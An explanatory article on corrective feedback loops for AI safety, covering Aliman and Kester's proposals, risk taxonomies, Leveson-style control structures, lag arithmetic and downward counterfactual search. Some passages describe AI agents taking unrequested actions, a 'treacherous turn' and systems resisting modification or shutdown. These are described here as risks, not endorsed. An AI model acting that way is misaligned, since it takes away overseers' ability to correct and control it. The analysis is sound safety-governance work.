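# Corrective feedback loops for AI safety

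## What is a corrective feedback loop for AI safety, and why was it proposed?

In a feedback loop, the observed results of an action change the next action. For example, a person whose shower is too cold turns the tap, feels the water again, and then turns the tap a little further or a little back. Cybernetics is the study of how systems behave in response to feedback, and *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) presents AI safety as a rediscovery of that field's problems in a new setting.

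In a corrective feedback loop for AI safety, regulators, companies and researchers across a society try to foresee how AI systems could cause harm, watch for the harms they failed to foresee, repair what went wrong, and then change their rules and forecasts. The full name is a corrective socio-technological feedback loop, because observing and adjusting involve people, institutions and technology together.

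A corrective feedback loop combines reactive measures, which respond to a failure or harm that has already occurred, with proactive measures, which address a harm that someone foresees but that has not occurred. For example, *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy, 2020) describes a fraudster who used a deep-learning clone of a chief executive's voice to obtain about $243,000. If a company responds to such a fraud by requiring a second confirmation for large transfers, that is a reactive measure. If it hires testers to try the trick on its own staff before any criminal does, that is a proactive measure. In a corrective loop, the testers use any fraud that gets through to decide what to try next. A law against all voice-cloning software would instead be a prohibition, a rule that forbids an activity or system outright, whatever safeguards accompany it.

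### Where the phrase comes from

The proposal came from a small group around Nadisha-Marie Aliman, then at Utrecht University, and Leon Kester of TNO, a Dutch research organisation. Their co-authors included Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who had been classifying the dangers of AI since the mid-2010s.

At first the loop was about the goals people give to machines. In *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, Aliman and Kester (2019) worried about "perverse instantiation", in which a machine satisfies the wording of a goal but defeats its purpose. In the standard example, people ask an AI to make them smile and it paralyses their faces into permanent grins. Aliman and Kester wanted society to write its goals down as a utility function, a rule that scores possible courses of events, and to rewrite that function as science, technology and people's values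 changed. They suggested that people might try out possible futures in virtual reality before scoring them, since people are poor at predicting how much they will like a future. They called this repeated rewriting a "socio-technological feedback-loop", a term they credited to their own earlier work.

Later that year, Aliman, Kester and colleagues, in *Orthogonality-based disentanglement of responsibilities for ethical intelligent systems*, separated a system's ability to solve problems from the human values that people encode in it, so that different parties could be responsible for each. They expected this separation to produce a "transformative" feedback loop. In *Moral programming*, Aliman and Kester (2022) described the idea more simply as separating the "what" from the "how", and drew the result as a diagram of nested loops.

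*Sustainable AI Safety?* (Aliman, Kester and colleagues, 2019) also uses the word "corrective". It considers AI governance alongside the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals and concludes that nobody can guarantee sustainable AI safety, and that the international community's goals and values may change over time. The paper suggests that governance could still aim for a scientific approach within a "corrective socio-technological feedback-loop", and it stresses education and strong institutions for this purpose.

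Aliman, Elands and colleagues made the fullest argument in 2020. Their paper, *Error-Correction for AI Safety*, widened the loop from badly chosen goals to errors, attacks and malicious designs of every kind. They recommended combining proactive strategies with reactive corrections in AI governance, and using methods that are "corrective instead of prohibitive" as an alternative to research bans. Aliman's doctoral research at Utrecht describes the same pairing as predicting errors and correcting them once they happen.

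So the phrase has been used narrowly, for revising an AI system's goals, and broadly, for correcting AI failures in general. The two senses are compatible, since rewriting a bad goal is one way to correct a failure, but the loop serves rather different purposes in different papers. Others have since reached similar ideas through engineering. For example, *The Social Responsibility Stack* (2025) treats AI governance as a control problem that covers software, people and organisations together.

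### The argument from unpredictable knowledge

Aliman and colleagues argue that foresight is not enough on its own, based on a claim they take from the philosopher Karl Popper that "no society can predict, scientifically, its own future states of knowledge". This is almost a matter of logic, since anyone who could state today what will be discovered next year would already have discovered it.

The argument also covers deliberate misuse. A new way to misuse an AI system is a discovery that depends on the attacker's creativity, so defenders cannot list every future attack in advance. In the observatory paper, Aliman and colleagues extend the point to honest mistakes, since future failures may come from kinds of error that nobody yet knows about. Some attacks and errors will get past the precautions, so society also needs a standing way to notice failures and repair them.

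A defence can work even if the defender doesn't know what the attack will be. For example, a hospital that keeps its diagnostic system off the internet blocks a whole class of remote attacks, including ones that nobody has invented. Popper's point therefore rules out only a guarantee that the precautions are complete. The observatory paper makes this more careful claim by comparison with cybersecurity, where a test that finds no vulnerability does not prove that there is none. In the 2020 argument for the loop, errors and attacks occur "inevitably", a stronger claim that logic alone does not support.

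The observatory paper describes a constant race between attackers and defenders of machine-learning systems, with working methods for fooling medical AI, e-mail protection and autonomous vehicles. Given that record, it would be rash to rely on precautions being complete, so the conclusion that correction is necessary seems sound.

The argument gives no reason to think that correction is sufficient. Correction works only if someone notices the failure, the damage leaves people able to act, and a remedy is available in time. Popper's point applies to remedies too. A remedy for a new kind of attack is future knowledge, so nobody can promise that it will be found before the harm is done. The paper also accepts that AI systems without consciousness can lead to existential risks, that is, threats to the survival of humanity, and nobody would be left to correct a failure that caused human extinction.

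Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a separate work that also uses the term "corrective feedback loops", reaches a similarly balanced conclusion. After a serious incident, companies might recall products, legislatures might pass laws and states might sign agreements. Carlsmith thinks such steps, together with technical work on making AI systems do what their builders intend, could well be enough to avert catastrophe. But he worries that the faster AI capabilities grow, the less time the world will have to learn from failures and respond, and that growth could become very fast if AI development is itself increasingly automated.

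The argument also doesn't specify how to divide a safety budget between precaution and repair. A government could spend nine tenths on either one and the rest on the other and still satisfy it. The argument doesn't rule out banning a particular system either, because a legislature could watch a product fail, conclude that no safeguard works, and ban it in response to that feedback. The proposal's rejection of research bans therefore needs separate justification.

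### Type I systems, Type II systems and the risk table

In the argument so far, all the creativity belongs to human beings. That follows from the way the authors divide systems into two classes.

Aliman and colleagues first defined a Type II system as one that can form hypotheses about what could happen, what could have happened and why, including what it could itself do or have done. They assumed that anything with all of these abilities would be conscious. All other systems were Type I. They later defined Type II systems as those that can consciously create and understand explanatory knowledge, and Type I systems as all others. Human beings are the only known Type II systems. Aliman and Kester consider other animals conscious but still Type I. They see no law of nature that forbids a Type II AI, but they believe no such AI exists.

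Type I and Type II systems differ in how people could make them safe. People can try to control a Type I system, but they cannot bring it to share their values, because it does not understand those values. They could hope to agree on values with a Type II system, but they could not control it in the long run, just as they cannot control one another. Aliman and Kester call this trade-off the "AI safety paradox". The division does not depend on intelligence, so a machine far more intelligent than any person could still be Type I. It does not depend on danger either, and Aliman and Kester liken asking which type is more dangerous to comparing humans with knives. They recommend corrective methods for both types, but for existing AI the task is control.

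One sentence in the 2020 preprint of the observatory paper classifies all present-day AI systems as Type II. This is a mistake, because the same sentence describes Type II AI as non-existent, and Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy's published version (2021) has "Type I" instead.

The word "consciously" creates a more serious difficulty. Researchers can test whether an AI system can create explanations, and the answer may change from one generation of models to the next, but there is no agreed test for whether a system does so consciously. The confident claim that present AI is Type I, last made in 2022, therefore depends on the part of the definition that is hardest to check.

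The observatory paper sorts the dangers of Type I systems by whether someone caused them on purpose or by mistake, and by whether the system became dangerous before or after deployment (its release into use). It adapts this scheme from Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015). The table below gives the paper's simplified version, with examples based on the cases it records.

| When the system became dangerous | On purpose | By mistake |
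|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | Risk Ia: a fraudster creates a clone of a chief executive's voice | Risk Ic: developers train face recognition on data that under-represent some groups, and it misidentifies people |
| After deployment | Risk Ib: an attacker fools the AI in an autonomous vehicle | Risk Id: face recognition fails when people put on masks during the COVID-19 pandemic |

At the time, nearly all known cases of risk Ib were demonstrations by security researchers. Some cases are hard to place, particularly where a design mistake and an unusual setting both contribute. A fuller version in *Error-Correction for AI Safety* has two more cells for the environment. One contains an AI of unknown origin, such as the program extracted from an extraterrestrial signal that Yampolskiy had imagined, and the other contains a stray bit flip in a computer's memory.

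Aliman and colleagues agree with Yampolskiy that deliberate malicious design, risk Ia, is the most important problem in AI safety. A malicious designer knows the system from the inside and works under few restrictions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a scenario in which people mistakenly deploy a superintelligent system worldwide with the wrong objective. Aliman and colleagues reply that the same system would be an even more pressing problem if someone had made its objective harmful on purpose.

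The table suits a corrective loop because almost every cell identifies someone who can act. Police can pursue the fraudster, engineers can harden the vehicle against attack, and developers can retrain the face-recognition system or tell its users where it fails. There is also a psychological reason to insist on identifying the people responsible. Research cited in the paper suggests that the more harm people see, the more readily they attribute intention to whatever caused it. After a grave AI accident with no obvious culprit, the public might wrongly blame the machine instead of the people who built it.

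### Actions nobody asked for

The table is clear, but it gives every Type I danger an external cause: malice, human error or chance. In 2026, AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in a series of steps, took actions that nobody had asked for. "On purpose" does not describe these actions because no person intended them, and "by mistake" fits only loosely because they came from the agents' own operation, not from an operator's wrong command.

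Yampolskiy's original table came closer to such cases because it had a further column, "Independently", for dangers with internal causes. Strictly, he meant systems that modify themselves, so an agent that leaves its own code alone would not quite fit there either. But his discussion of that column also included groups of AIs that are safe individually but become dangerous together, and systems that pass every test for years while waiting for a chance to take over. In *Error-Correction for AI Safety*, Aliman and her co-authors limited internal causes to Type II systems and divided them into the system's intentional acts and its mistakes. They also hold that no Type II AI exists, so by their classification no present system can have an internal cause of danger. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks from earlier classifications, also started from Yampolskiy's table but allows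 the AI system itself to count as the cause.

Aliman and colleagues could reply by drawing on how they dealt with two earlier forms of the problem. One is instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources. They call this a design-time mistake, because the developers must have given the system the reasoning abilities that instrumental convergence requires. The other is the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop behaving well. They argue that a Type I system cannot betray anyone, but that bad design can make it behave as if it had, with tremendous damage. By the same reasoning, an agent's unrequested action belongs under risk Ic, because somebody chose the agent's training, tools and goal badly.

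This is right as a statement about responsibility and worth keeping, because a company should not be able to escape blame by saying that its agent did it. But using it to explain causes has significant drawbacks.

Risk Ic now includes a typing error in the code, a skewed set of training photographs and a plan that an agent arrived at by itself, although investigators would find these by different means and engineers would repair them differently. Worse, no conceivable behaviour of a Type I system could fall outside the table, because any surprise counts as a design mistake after the fact. A classification does not have to be refutable like a theory, but it is hard to notice what is missing from one that can absorb anything, which is awkward for a paper that relies so much on Popper.

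The reply also directs attention to the wrong moment by suggesting that people should look for the fault in the design, before release. An agent's unrequested action may depend on what it encounters while it works, so somebody has to watch the agent as well as the people who might misuse it. The argument from unpredictable knowledge also changes once machines can produce courses of action that their makers did not foresee. This new source of surprises strengthens the case for keeping a means of correction, but the correction itself becomes harder to rely on. Yampolskiy warned in 2015 that a system may try to protect itself from modification or shutdown unless its designers have built it to accept both.

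Investigators could replace the table's single entry for each failure with two. The first would be what triggered the harm, which may be the system's own conduct, and the second would be the person or company still accountable for it. This would keep what is sound in the reply, and neither entry depends on whether the machine is conscious.

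## What parts does such a loop need, and how fast must it run?

A corrective loop needs people to detect a failure, diagnose its cause, decide what to do, correct the fault, and check that the correction worked, in that order.

Engineers use similar lists. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist at MIT who studies accidents, lists detection, measurement, diagnosis and response. *The Social Responsibility Stack*, by the engineer Otman Basir, lists detection, diagnosis, mitigation and verification for AI systems already in use. Neither list includes the decision, which Basir leaves to a separate governance board. The decision should be listed separately because the person who understands a fault often lacks the authority to suspend the product.

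Leveson requires a control to complete all its steps before any loss occurs. A corrective loop also has to work after a first loss.

### One fault, followed through the loop

Imagine an online pharmacy with a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. On a Monday the pharmacy installs an update, and after that the chatbot sometimes tells parents the adult dose of a painkiller when they ask about a child.

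A pharmacist reads a sample of conversations every day, and on Wednesday she finds three wrong doses. Without her, the pharmacy would learn about the fault from a hospital or a newspaper. Its usual statistics wouldn't reveal the fault, and might even improve, because a parent who gets a confident answer has no reason to ask again.

The engineers then diagnose the fault by comparing the three conversations with others. They find that the updated chatbot loses track of the child's age in long conversations and uses the adult leaflet instead. Without this diagnosis, they might block only questions about that one painkiller, and the chatbot would keep giving adult doses of cough syrup for children.

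Somebody now has to decide whether to switch the chatbot off, restore the old version, or keep it running with restrictions. The pharmacy has given its chief pharmacist this authority. That afternoon she orders a repair and starts sending every question about a child to a human colleague. If nobody had this authority, the wrong doses would continue until the next management meeting, even though the engineers knew exactly what was wrong.

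To correct the fault, engineers rewrite the software so that it keeps the child's age throughout the conversation, and staff contact the parents who received wrong dosing advice. The decision has no effect until this work is done. Engineers can also easily correct a fault in one place and leave it in another, for example by repairing the chatbot on the website but not the copy in the pharmacy's phone app.

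The pharmacy still has to check the result. Engineers repeat the conversations that failed, try new ones about other medicines, and read a larger sample of live conversations for two weeks. A log entry recording that the update was installed is not enough. Leveson describes major accidents, including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, in which operators commanded a valve to move and saw a signal that it had moved when it had not. The signal showed the electrical command to the valve, not the valve's position.

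The pharmacy then adds long conversations about children to the tests that every future update must pass, so a reactive measure leads to a proactive one.

### An inner loop and an outer loop

The pharmacy can repair its chatbot but cannot change the law on medicines. Aliman and Kester accounted for this difference in their 2022 chapter by drawing a small feedback loop inside a larger one.

The inner loop connects an AI system with its operator, called the "stakeholder" in the diagram. The operator gives the system a goal function, a machine-readable rule for scoring possible actions. The system acts on that function and sends back information about its choices, including counterfactuals, which describe what would happen if it acted differently. The operator can use this information to adjust the system.

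The outer loop runs through the legislature, the operator, the AI system and its environment. The legislature passes laws that limit which goal functions an operator may use. The operator writes a function within those limits, the system acts, and legislators observe the results and revise the law. Manufacturers support the loop by testing the system before release and throughout its life, and courts can support it by using stored counterfactuals as evidence after an accident.

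Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, compared the regular revision of these goal functions to votes in a democracy. Their mathematics shows why they expected a goal function to go out of date. A classical utilitarian function, U(s′), scores only the outcome s′. They proposed a function of the form

U_x((s, a, s′), t),

in which a particular person x, at time t, scores the whole change from situation s through action a to situation s′.

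Suppose one parent ends up without a dose because the chatbot ignored her question, and another because the chatbot sent her to a doctor. A function that scores only whether the parent received a dose would score both cases the same, although most people would judge them differently. The letter x is there because people disagree about such cases, and t because a person's judgement can change after discussion and experience. Aliman and Kester also think a goal function needs enough variety to match that of human moral judgement.

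The comparison with voting suits the revision of values but not the repair of faults, which needs a faster loop. A society might reasonably review every few years how cautious medical chatbots should be, but it could not wait that long to stop one from recommending adult doses for children. The operator therefore needs enough authority to act between revisions of the law.

### Can people change the goal without changing the ability?

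The nested design depends on separating "what" the system should achieve from "how" it achieves it. Aliman and Kester use this separation to divide responsibility. Legislators and operators would answer for the goals, and manufacturers for the system's ability to achieve them. If the two were mixed, a new goal might damage the chatbot's arithmetic, and a technical update might change its values. The operator and the manufacturer could then blame each other after an accident. Each revision of the goals would also cast doubt on earlier tests of the system's ability.

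Aliman and Kester make a weaker assumption than the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, under which intelligence and final goals can vary freely across all possible agents. They need only one type of AI system in which people can combine goals and abilities freely, and they point to systems that plan by maximising a utility function.

For example, a route planner can use one piece of code to search for routes and another to score them. An engineer can then replace "shortest" with "fewest motorways" in the scoring code without changing the search code.

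Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, have no separate utility function that a legislature could remove and replace. Training adjusts one large set of numbers, which produces both the model's knowledge of medicine and its tendency to be careful with questions about children.

Operators have a partial substitute, because they can revise a goal quickly by changing a written instruction placed in front of every conversation. The pharmacy could write "never give a dose for a child" and change it a minute later without retraining the model. But the model applies the instruction using the numbers that training produced, so the instruction's practical effect depends on the manufacturer. The pharmacy might leave its instruction unchanged, install a new version of the model, and find that the chatbot now treats a question about a fifteen-year-old as a question about an adult.

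A written instruction also has the ambiguity of ordinary language, which is why Aliman and Kester asked for machine-readable goal functions. For example, "Never give a dose for a child" does not specify whether the chatbot may read out the dose printed on the packet.

The argument in the 2022 chapter is about how systems are built and does not rest on experiments with language models. Researchers could test the separation in two steps. First, they could keep the model fixed, change only its written goal, and measure whether its behavior follows the new goal in unforeseen situations while its ability at unrelated tasks stays the same. Then they could keep the goal fixed, update the model, and see whether its behavior changes.

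Until such tests show otherwise, the separation in language models looks too weak to divide responsibility cleanly. Aliman and Kester's design therefore fits a planner better than the chatbots people now use, though this does not refute their argument, which needs only one suitable type of system. Chatbot operators should test the whole system after any change to the instruction or the model.

### Control at every level

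Aliman and Kester's diagram shows the main parties but not how to find a broken connection between them. Leveson offers a method for that. She treats safety as a property of the whole system, not of its parts. In one of her examples, a chemical reactor overheated although every component worked as specified. The computer had just begun to increase the flow of cooling water when it received an unrelated warning about low oil. Its instructions for any warning were to sound an alarm and leave the valves as they were, so the flow stayed low.

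Leveson starts with a safety constraint, a condition that the system must never violate, and asks who or what enforces it. In her hierarchical safety control structure, each level imposes constraints on the level below and receives feedback about whether they hold. The levels can run from a legislature through a regulator and a company's managers down to engineers and software.

Each constraint leads to more detailed ones further down. For the reactor, a temperature limit leads to a requirement that water flow whenever catalyst enters, and then to a rule about the order in which the software opens two valves. For the pharmacy, a law against unsafe medical advice might lead the managers to require a check of every child's age, and the engineers to block any dose when the age is missing.

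An analyst can then check each level of the structure for a constraint that nobody enforces or a report that nobody receives. This is an advance on a diagram of two loops. The evidence in Leveson's book comes largely from past accidents, including a case in which an American jet shot down an American helicopter and the contamination of a Canadian town's water. Her analyses explain the accidents well, but a broken connection is easier to find after an accident than before one. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) lists as an open question whether Leveson's model is as useful for AI systems.

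Roel Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, carried her ideas over to AI. He took from her work four conditions that any controller must meet, whether it is a person, a program or both together:

- It must have a goal, including the safety constraints.
- It must be able to act on the process it controls.
- It must be able to observe the state of that process.
- It must have a model of how the process behaves.

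Dobbe applied these conditions to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. A risk-classification algorithm influenced their decisions, so the power to act was present. But the algorithm used illegitimate inputs, nobody had modelled what a false accusation would do to a family, and no safeguard prevented such accusations. Many families fell deep into debt, and some lost their homes. Dobbe argues that modelling these effects would have led designers to safeguards such as a proper appeals process.

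He also lists the ways a controller can go wrong. It can take an unsafe action, fail to take a necessary one, act at the wrong time, or stop an action too late or too soon. A correct action therefore counts as a failure if it comes too late.

Dobbe recommends audits, accident investigations and reporting systems as feedback about a system in operation, and he explains how each can fail. People may behave differently when they expect an audit. Investigators may look for one root cause and miss the conditions that made the accident likely. Staff may stop reporting problems if nobody follows up or if they fear blame. He also draws on the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who found that organisations under pressure to cut costs tend to let their defences weaken. A loop that works at first may therefore fail later, so somebody has to monitor the loop itself.

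Dobbe wrote that it would be "naive" to think these methods apply straightforwardly to AI. In 2022 he considered large language models unsafe by design, partly because developers struggled to impose reasonable safety requirements on them. Models have changed a great deal since then, but his first condition is still hard to meet for a general-purpose chatbot, because its designers have to state what it must never do across millions of different uses.

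*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) tests the approach in a Dutch city. The team, which included Dobbe, studied Avola, a program that applies the written rules on welfare benefits and helps caseworkers decide who is eligible. They began with the city's public register of algorithms and asked municipal staff, ombudsman staff and members of civil society organisations to add what was missing. They then used Leveson's method to look for ways a citizen could wrongly lose benefits without anyone correcting the mistake.

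According to the register, a caseworker makes the final decision. The researchers point out that a caseworker may trust a program that "implements the law" and miss an error caused by out-of-date personal data. A citizen can complain, but the city passes the complaint to the caseworker responsible for the case. The city's assessment of Avola's effects on fundamental rights noted that nobody tracked error metrics. It said errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to" them.

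If staff treat each complaint separately, they may correct the decision about one citizen and never see that the same rule has led to wrong decisions about fifty others. Nobody would then ask the developers to change the rule. In terms of the five functions, the city might detect and correct individual errors but never diagnose the fault in the program.

The study shows that the method can find a plausible gap in a real system, but not that the gap has harmed anyone. The researchers had only eight participants, did not speak to the developers, and acknowledge that the supplier may have tested Avola more thoroughly than the city's documents suggest. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) also uses Leveson's method, to study how people could lose control of AI systems, and demonstrates it on an intelligence agency's surveillance system.

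### Turning the loop into numbers

A map of controls shows who should receive a report, but not how bad the figures must be before that person acts. *The Social Responsibility Stack* tries to fill this gap with measurements and thresholds.

One of its measures is the share of decisions that a person could meaningfully review or contest. If a hospital's AI system makes 1,000 decisions and 250 go through without such a review, the score is 1 − 250/1,000, or 0.75. That is below Basir's example threshold of 0.80, so it would trigger action. Other measures track whether a system's predictions for a group have drifted from their original pattern, whether users understand its explanations, and how much mental effort it requires of them.

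When a measure crosses its threshold, Basir recommends the smallest intervention that brings the system back within limits. He separates fast interventions, such as sending uncertain cases to a person, from slow ones, such as retraining a model or changing a policy. In his hospital example, the system's performance worsens for one group of patients while clinicians rely on it more. The governance board returns part of the system to an earlier version, restricts its automatic recommendations and orders retraining with more data from the affected group.

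This makes the loop much easier to operate, because staff know in advance what will count as a failure. But the thresholds are only as good as the measures behind them. If a clinician clicks "approve" without reading, that might still count as a human review. The pharmacy's chatbot could meet all the thresholds and still give a child the wrong dose, because none of them is based on whether a dose is correct.

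Basir's hospital, vehicle and public-service cases are illustrations, and he leaves tests in real deployments to future work. He also says that his equations do not guarantee stability, so repeated corrections may not bring a system back to normal. This lack of a guarantee matters most when information arrives late.

### How lag multiplies harm

A loop can have every necessary part and still fail because it is slow. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, imagined an automated bottle factory programmed to maximise productivity. By the time its owner learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, he is bankrupt from making bottles he cannot sell. The machine did exactly what he asked, and he could have stopped it in time if the information had reached him sooner.

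Aliman and Kester use Wiener's example to show how their inner loop could fail. An AI system may send its operator an accurate message that takes too long to understand. They reject deliberately limiting AI abilities to a human level and suggest, as one possible future strategy, improving communication in both directions. For example, the system could monitor a person's physiological arousal and display its own state more clearly. This might shorten the time an operator needs to understand a warning, but it would not help a legislature pass a law faster.

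Lag is the time from the start of a failure until its correction takes effect, so it includes the time people spend detecting the failure, diagnosing it, deciding what to do and correcting it. The outer loop usually has the longest lag. *Engineering a Safer World* gives the example of safety standards, which can take years, and Leveson would prefer company managers to take responsibility before government has to step in.

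A simple calculation shows how much lag can matter. Suppose a fault causes harm at a rate of h per month at first, and the rate doubles every d months, perhaps because more people use the product. Adding up the harm from the start until a correction takes effect after L months gives

total harm = h × (d / ln 2) × (2^(L/d) − 1),

where ln 2 is about 0.693. The table compares a steady rate of harm with doubling times of twelve and four months.

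| Lag before correction | Steady harm | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.1h | 0.1h | 0.1h |
| 2 months | 2h | 2.1h | 2.4h |
| 24 months | 24h | 52h | 364h |

These figures are illustrative. No source measures the doubling time of AI harm, and some faults cause steady or falling harm. The formula also adds harms together as if they were all alike, which would be wrong for irreversible harm.

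Over a lag of 24 months, harm that doubles every four months adds up to about fifteen times as much as steady harm, but over three days the two are almost equal. A slow loop therefore protects people only if the harm grows slowly, while a quick loop protects them even if nobody knows the growth rate.

Harm is greatest in the last months of the lag. With a doubling time of four months, reducing the lag from 24 months to 20 would cut the total harm from 364h to about 179h. The reduction is the same whether the four months come from faster detection or a faster decision, so an institution should first look for the slowest function.

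The pharmacy also reduced harm before it finished the repair. Suppose a temporary restriction takes effect after three days and prevents nine tenths of the harm, while the full correction still takes 24 months. Total harm falls from 364h to about 36h. This reduction is the main argument for giving operators the power to restrict a system before anyone fully understands the fault.

Some safeguards avoid the lag. Leveson calls them passive controls because they protect people just by being there. For example, if the wiring of a high-power electrical outlet runs through its protective door, opening the door breaks the circuit. An active control would need a sensor to detect the open door and a controller to cut the power, and either could fail. Similarly, the pharmacy could give its chatbot no information about doses. Leveson accepts that engineers often have good reasons to choose active controls,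 and the pharmacy would lose a useful service. But for the gravest harms, a safeguard with no lag may be worth that loss.

### When a late correction makes things worse

The growth calculation suggests that people should correct faults quickly and strongly, but a strong correction can do harm if it relies on old information.

Let x measure how far the pharmacy's chatbot is from the right level of caution. If x is positive, the chatbot is too lax and gives doses it should withhold. If x is negative, it is too strict and refuses to tell parents what is printed on the packet. Each month the pharmacy makes a correction equal to k times the error it sees.

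If the pharmacy knows the current error, next month's error is

x(t+1) = x(t) − k x(t).

Each month multiplies the error by 1 − k, so the error dies away for any k between 0 and 2. Now suppose the figures arrive a month late. The pharmacy then corrects this month's chatbot on the basis of last month's error:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k x(t−1).

This rule settles only for k between 0 and 1. Solutions of the form z^t must satisfy z² − z + k = 0. When k is greater than 1/4, both values of z are complex numbers of size √k. The error then swings between too lax and too strict, and the size of the swings is multiplied by √k each month, so they shrink if k is below 1 and grow if it is above 1.

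The table starts with a chatbot that has just become too lax by one unit, after a month without any error.

| Month | k = 0.5, figures a month late | k = 1.2, figures a month late | k = 1.2, current figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.00 | −1.40 | −0.01 |
| 4 | −0.25 | −1.16 | 0.00 |
| 5 | −0.25 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| 6 | −0.13 | 1.91 | 0.00 |
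| 7 | 0.00 | 1.29 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 0.06 | −1.01 | 0.00 |
| 9 | 0.06 | −2.55 | 0.00 |

With k = 0.5, the chatbot becomes slightly too strict and then settles. With k = 1.2 and late figures, it is much too strict in month 3, much too lax in month 6 and stricter than ever in month 9. The figures are accurate throughout, but the pharmacy has already changed the chatbot by the time each set arrives. With up-to-date figures, the same strong correction removes nearly all of the error within two months.

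Real managers would probably notice the swings and stop following the rule. Still, the example shows that delay is different from inaccurate measurement. *The Social Responsibility Stack* puts reporting delays into the same term of its equations as measurement noise, but the pharmacy's figures contain no noise, and the delay alone halves the range of corrections that settle.

The pharmacy could use weaker corrections, but then the original harm would last longer. It could also get its figures sooner, which would help with both problems. If neither option is acceptable, it can make a strong correction and then wait for figures that show the result before it corrects again. If it corrects only every second month, the chatbot doesn't change in the month between, so last month's figure is still accurate. Even k = 1.2 then brings the error from 1 to −0.2 and next to 0.04.

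## How can recorded failures be used to anticipate worse ones?

The pharmacy can now test for the fault it has found, but the next one may be different and worse. In their 2020 paper on AI observatories, which are organisations that monitor AI's effects on society, Aliman and colleagues proposed looking for such faults in two stages. Researchers first document what has gone wrong, then ask how each event could plausibly have turned out worse. Psychologists call this worse version a downward counterfactual. In the pharmacy's case, the medicine might have been a strong sedative instead of a painkiller, and the child might have stopped breathing.

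### Woo's search for worse disasters

The second stage adapts the work of Gordon Woo, a catastrophe-risk analyst in London. Woo (2019) explains in *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events* that records of earthquakes and floods are short and the worst events are rare, so analysts who rely on the record leave out disasters that could happen. He suggests that a group choose a notable past event and take turns proposing changes that would have made the loss a little greater, until nobody can think of another plausible change.

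An earthquake killed about 9,000 people in Nepal in April 2015. It struck around noon on a Saturday, when the schools were empty. Woo puts the chance of it striking during lessons at about 20 per cent, and estimates that the death toll might then have exceeded 25,000. An official who looked only at the actual deaths would have underestimated the danger of the school buildings.

Woo also applies the search to the attacks of 11 September 2001. In October 1999 an EgyptAir pilot deliberately crashed his aircraft into the Atlantic after leaving New York. He could have crashed earlier, in Queens, or turned back and flown into a Manhattan skyscraper. Woo cites an account that Osama bin Laden thought of the skyscraper possibility when he heard about the crash.

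Someone could have conceived of the attack in advance, but an analyst would not necessarily have singled it out. Woo accepts that past events have many thousands of possible variations. A group meeting in 1999 might also have listed a stadium, a refinery and a bridge, with no reason to put the skyscraper first. Woo had the benefit of hindsight, since he already knew which attack his steps had to lead to. Analysts can avoid this problem only by recording their search before the event.

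### From fifteen clusters to eight

Aliman and colleagues took over Woo's idea but designed their own steps. They rated harm from 1 to 5, where 1 means almost no harm, 2 minor harm, 3 major harm, 4 death and 5 a threat to humanity's existence. They set the threshold at 4 for illustration, partly because people disagree less about deaths than about lesser harms. The procedure has four steps:

1. The researchers assign each recorded event to a cell of their risk table, or to a spare category if it fits nowhere.
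2. They group the events in each cell into clusters of similar events.
3. They take every event in turn and try to imagine a plausible worse version whose harm is at least 4. If they cannot find one within a time limit they have set themselves, they discard the event.
4. They put the remaining events back into their clusters. A cluster survives if at least one of its events does.

The events came from a keyword search of web articles published between 2018 and 2020. The researchers grouped the events into 15 clusters and kept 8 of them.

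| Risk | Clusters kept | Clusters discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Ia: on purpose, before deployment | Defamation, harassment and sextortion; disinformation; voyeurism; research on malicious designs; "automated disconcertion" | Impersonation and other cybercrime; espionage and profiling |
| Ib: on purpose, after deployment | Research on attacks against deployed systems | None |
| Ic: by mistake, before deployment | "Automated peer pressure" | Bias; poor performance; policing tools that threaten privacy; pseudo-scientific assumptions; persuasive and targeted AI |
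| Id: by mistake, after deployment | Unexpected uses and surroundings | None |

"Automated disconcertion" is confusion caused by people knowing that deepfakes exist. In Gabon, for example, many people mistook a genuine video of the president for a deepfake, which contributed to an attempted coup. "Automated peer pressure" is social pressure on social media that sustains itself without anyone deliberately exerting it.

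A separate group of researchers then wrote stories about the surviving clusters. They were not shown the worse versions the first group had imagined, so that those examples would not narrow their thinking. Afterwards they added any of the first group's ideas they had missed.

The third step is the weakest because it depends on what a few people think of in a limited time. The discarded cluster on bias included inaccurate AI-aided diagnosis, which could obviously kill a patient if it missed a cancer. The impersonation cluster included a romance scammer who used a deepfake video to obtain about $287,000 from a widow. Elsewhere the paper counts suicide as a plausible worse outcome of sextortion, and a person who has lost her savings might also take her own life. By the paper's rule, both clusters should probably have been kept.

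A seismologist using Woo's search can check whether a fault could have ruptured further north and estimate how likely that was. Aliman and colleagues borrowed the search only "at a conceptual level" and attach no probabilities to their worse versions of recorded failures, so their method produces eight clusters with no indication of which to deal with first.

### One cluster, from record to countermeasure

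The cluster on defamation, harassment and sextortion (extortion with sexual images) began with a record of deepfake videos that placed women's faces in pornography. By 2020, there were already warnings that criminals might use deepfakes for sextortion.

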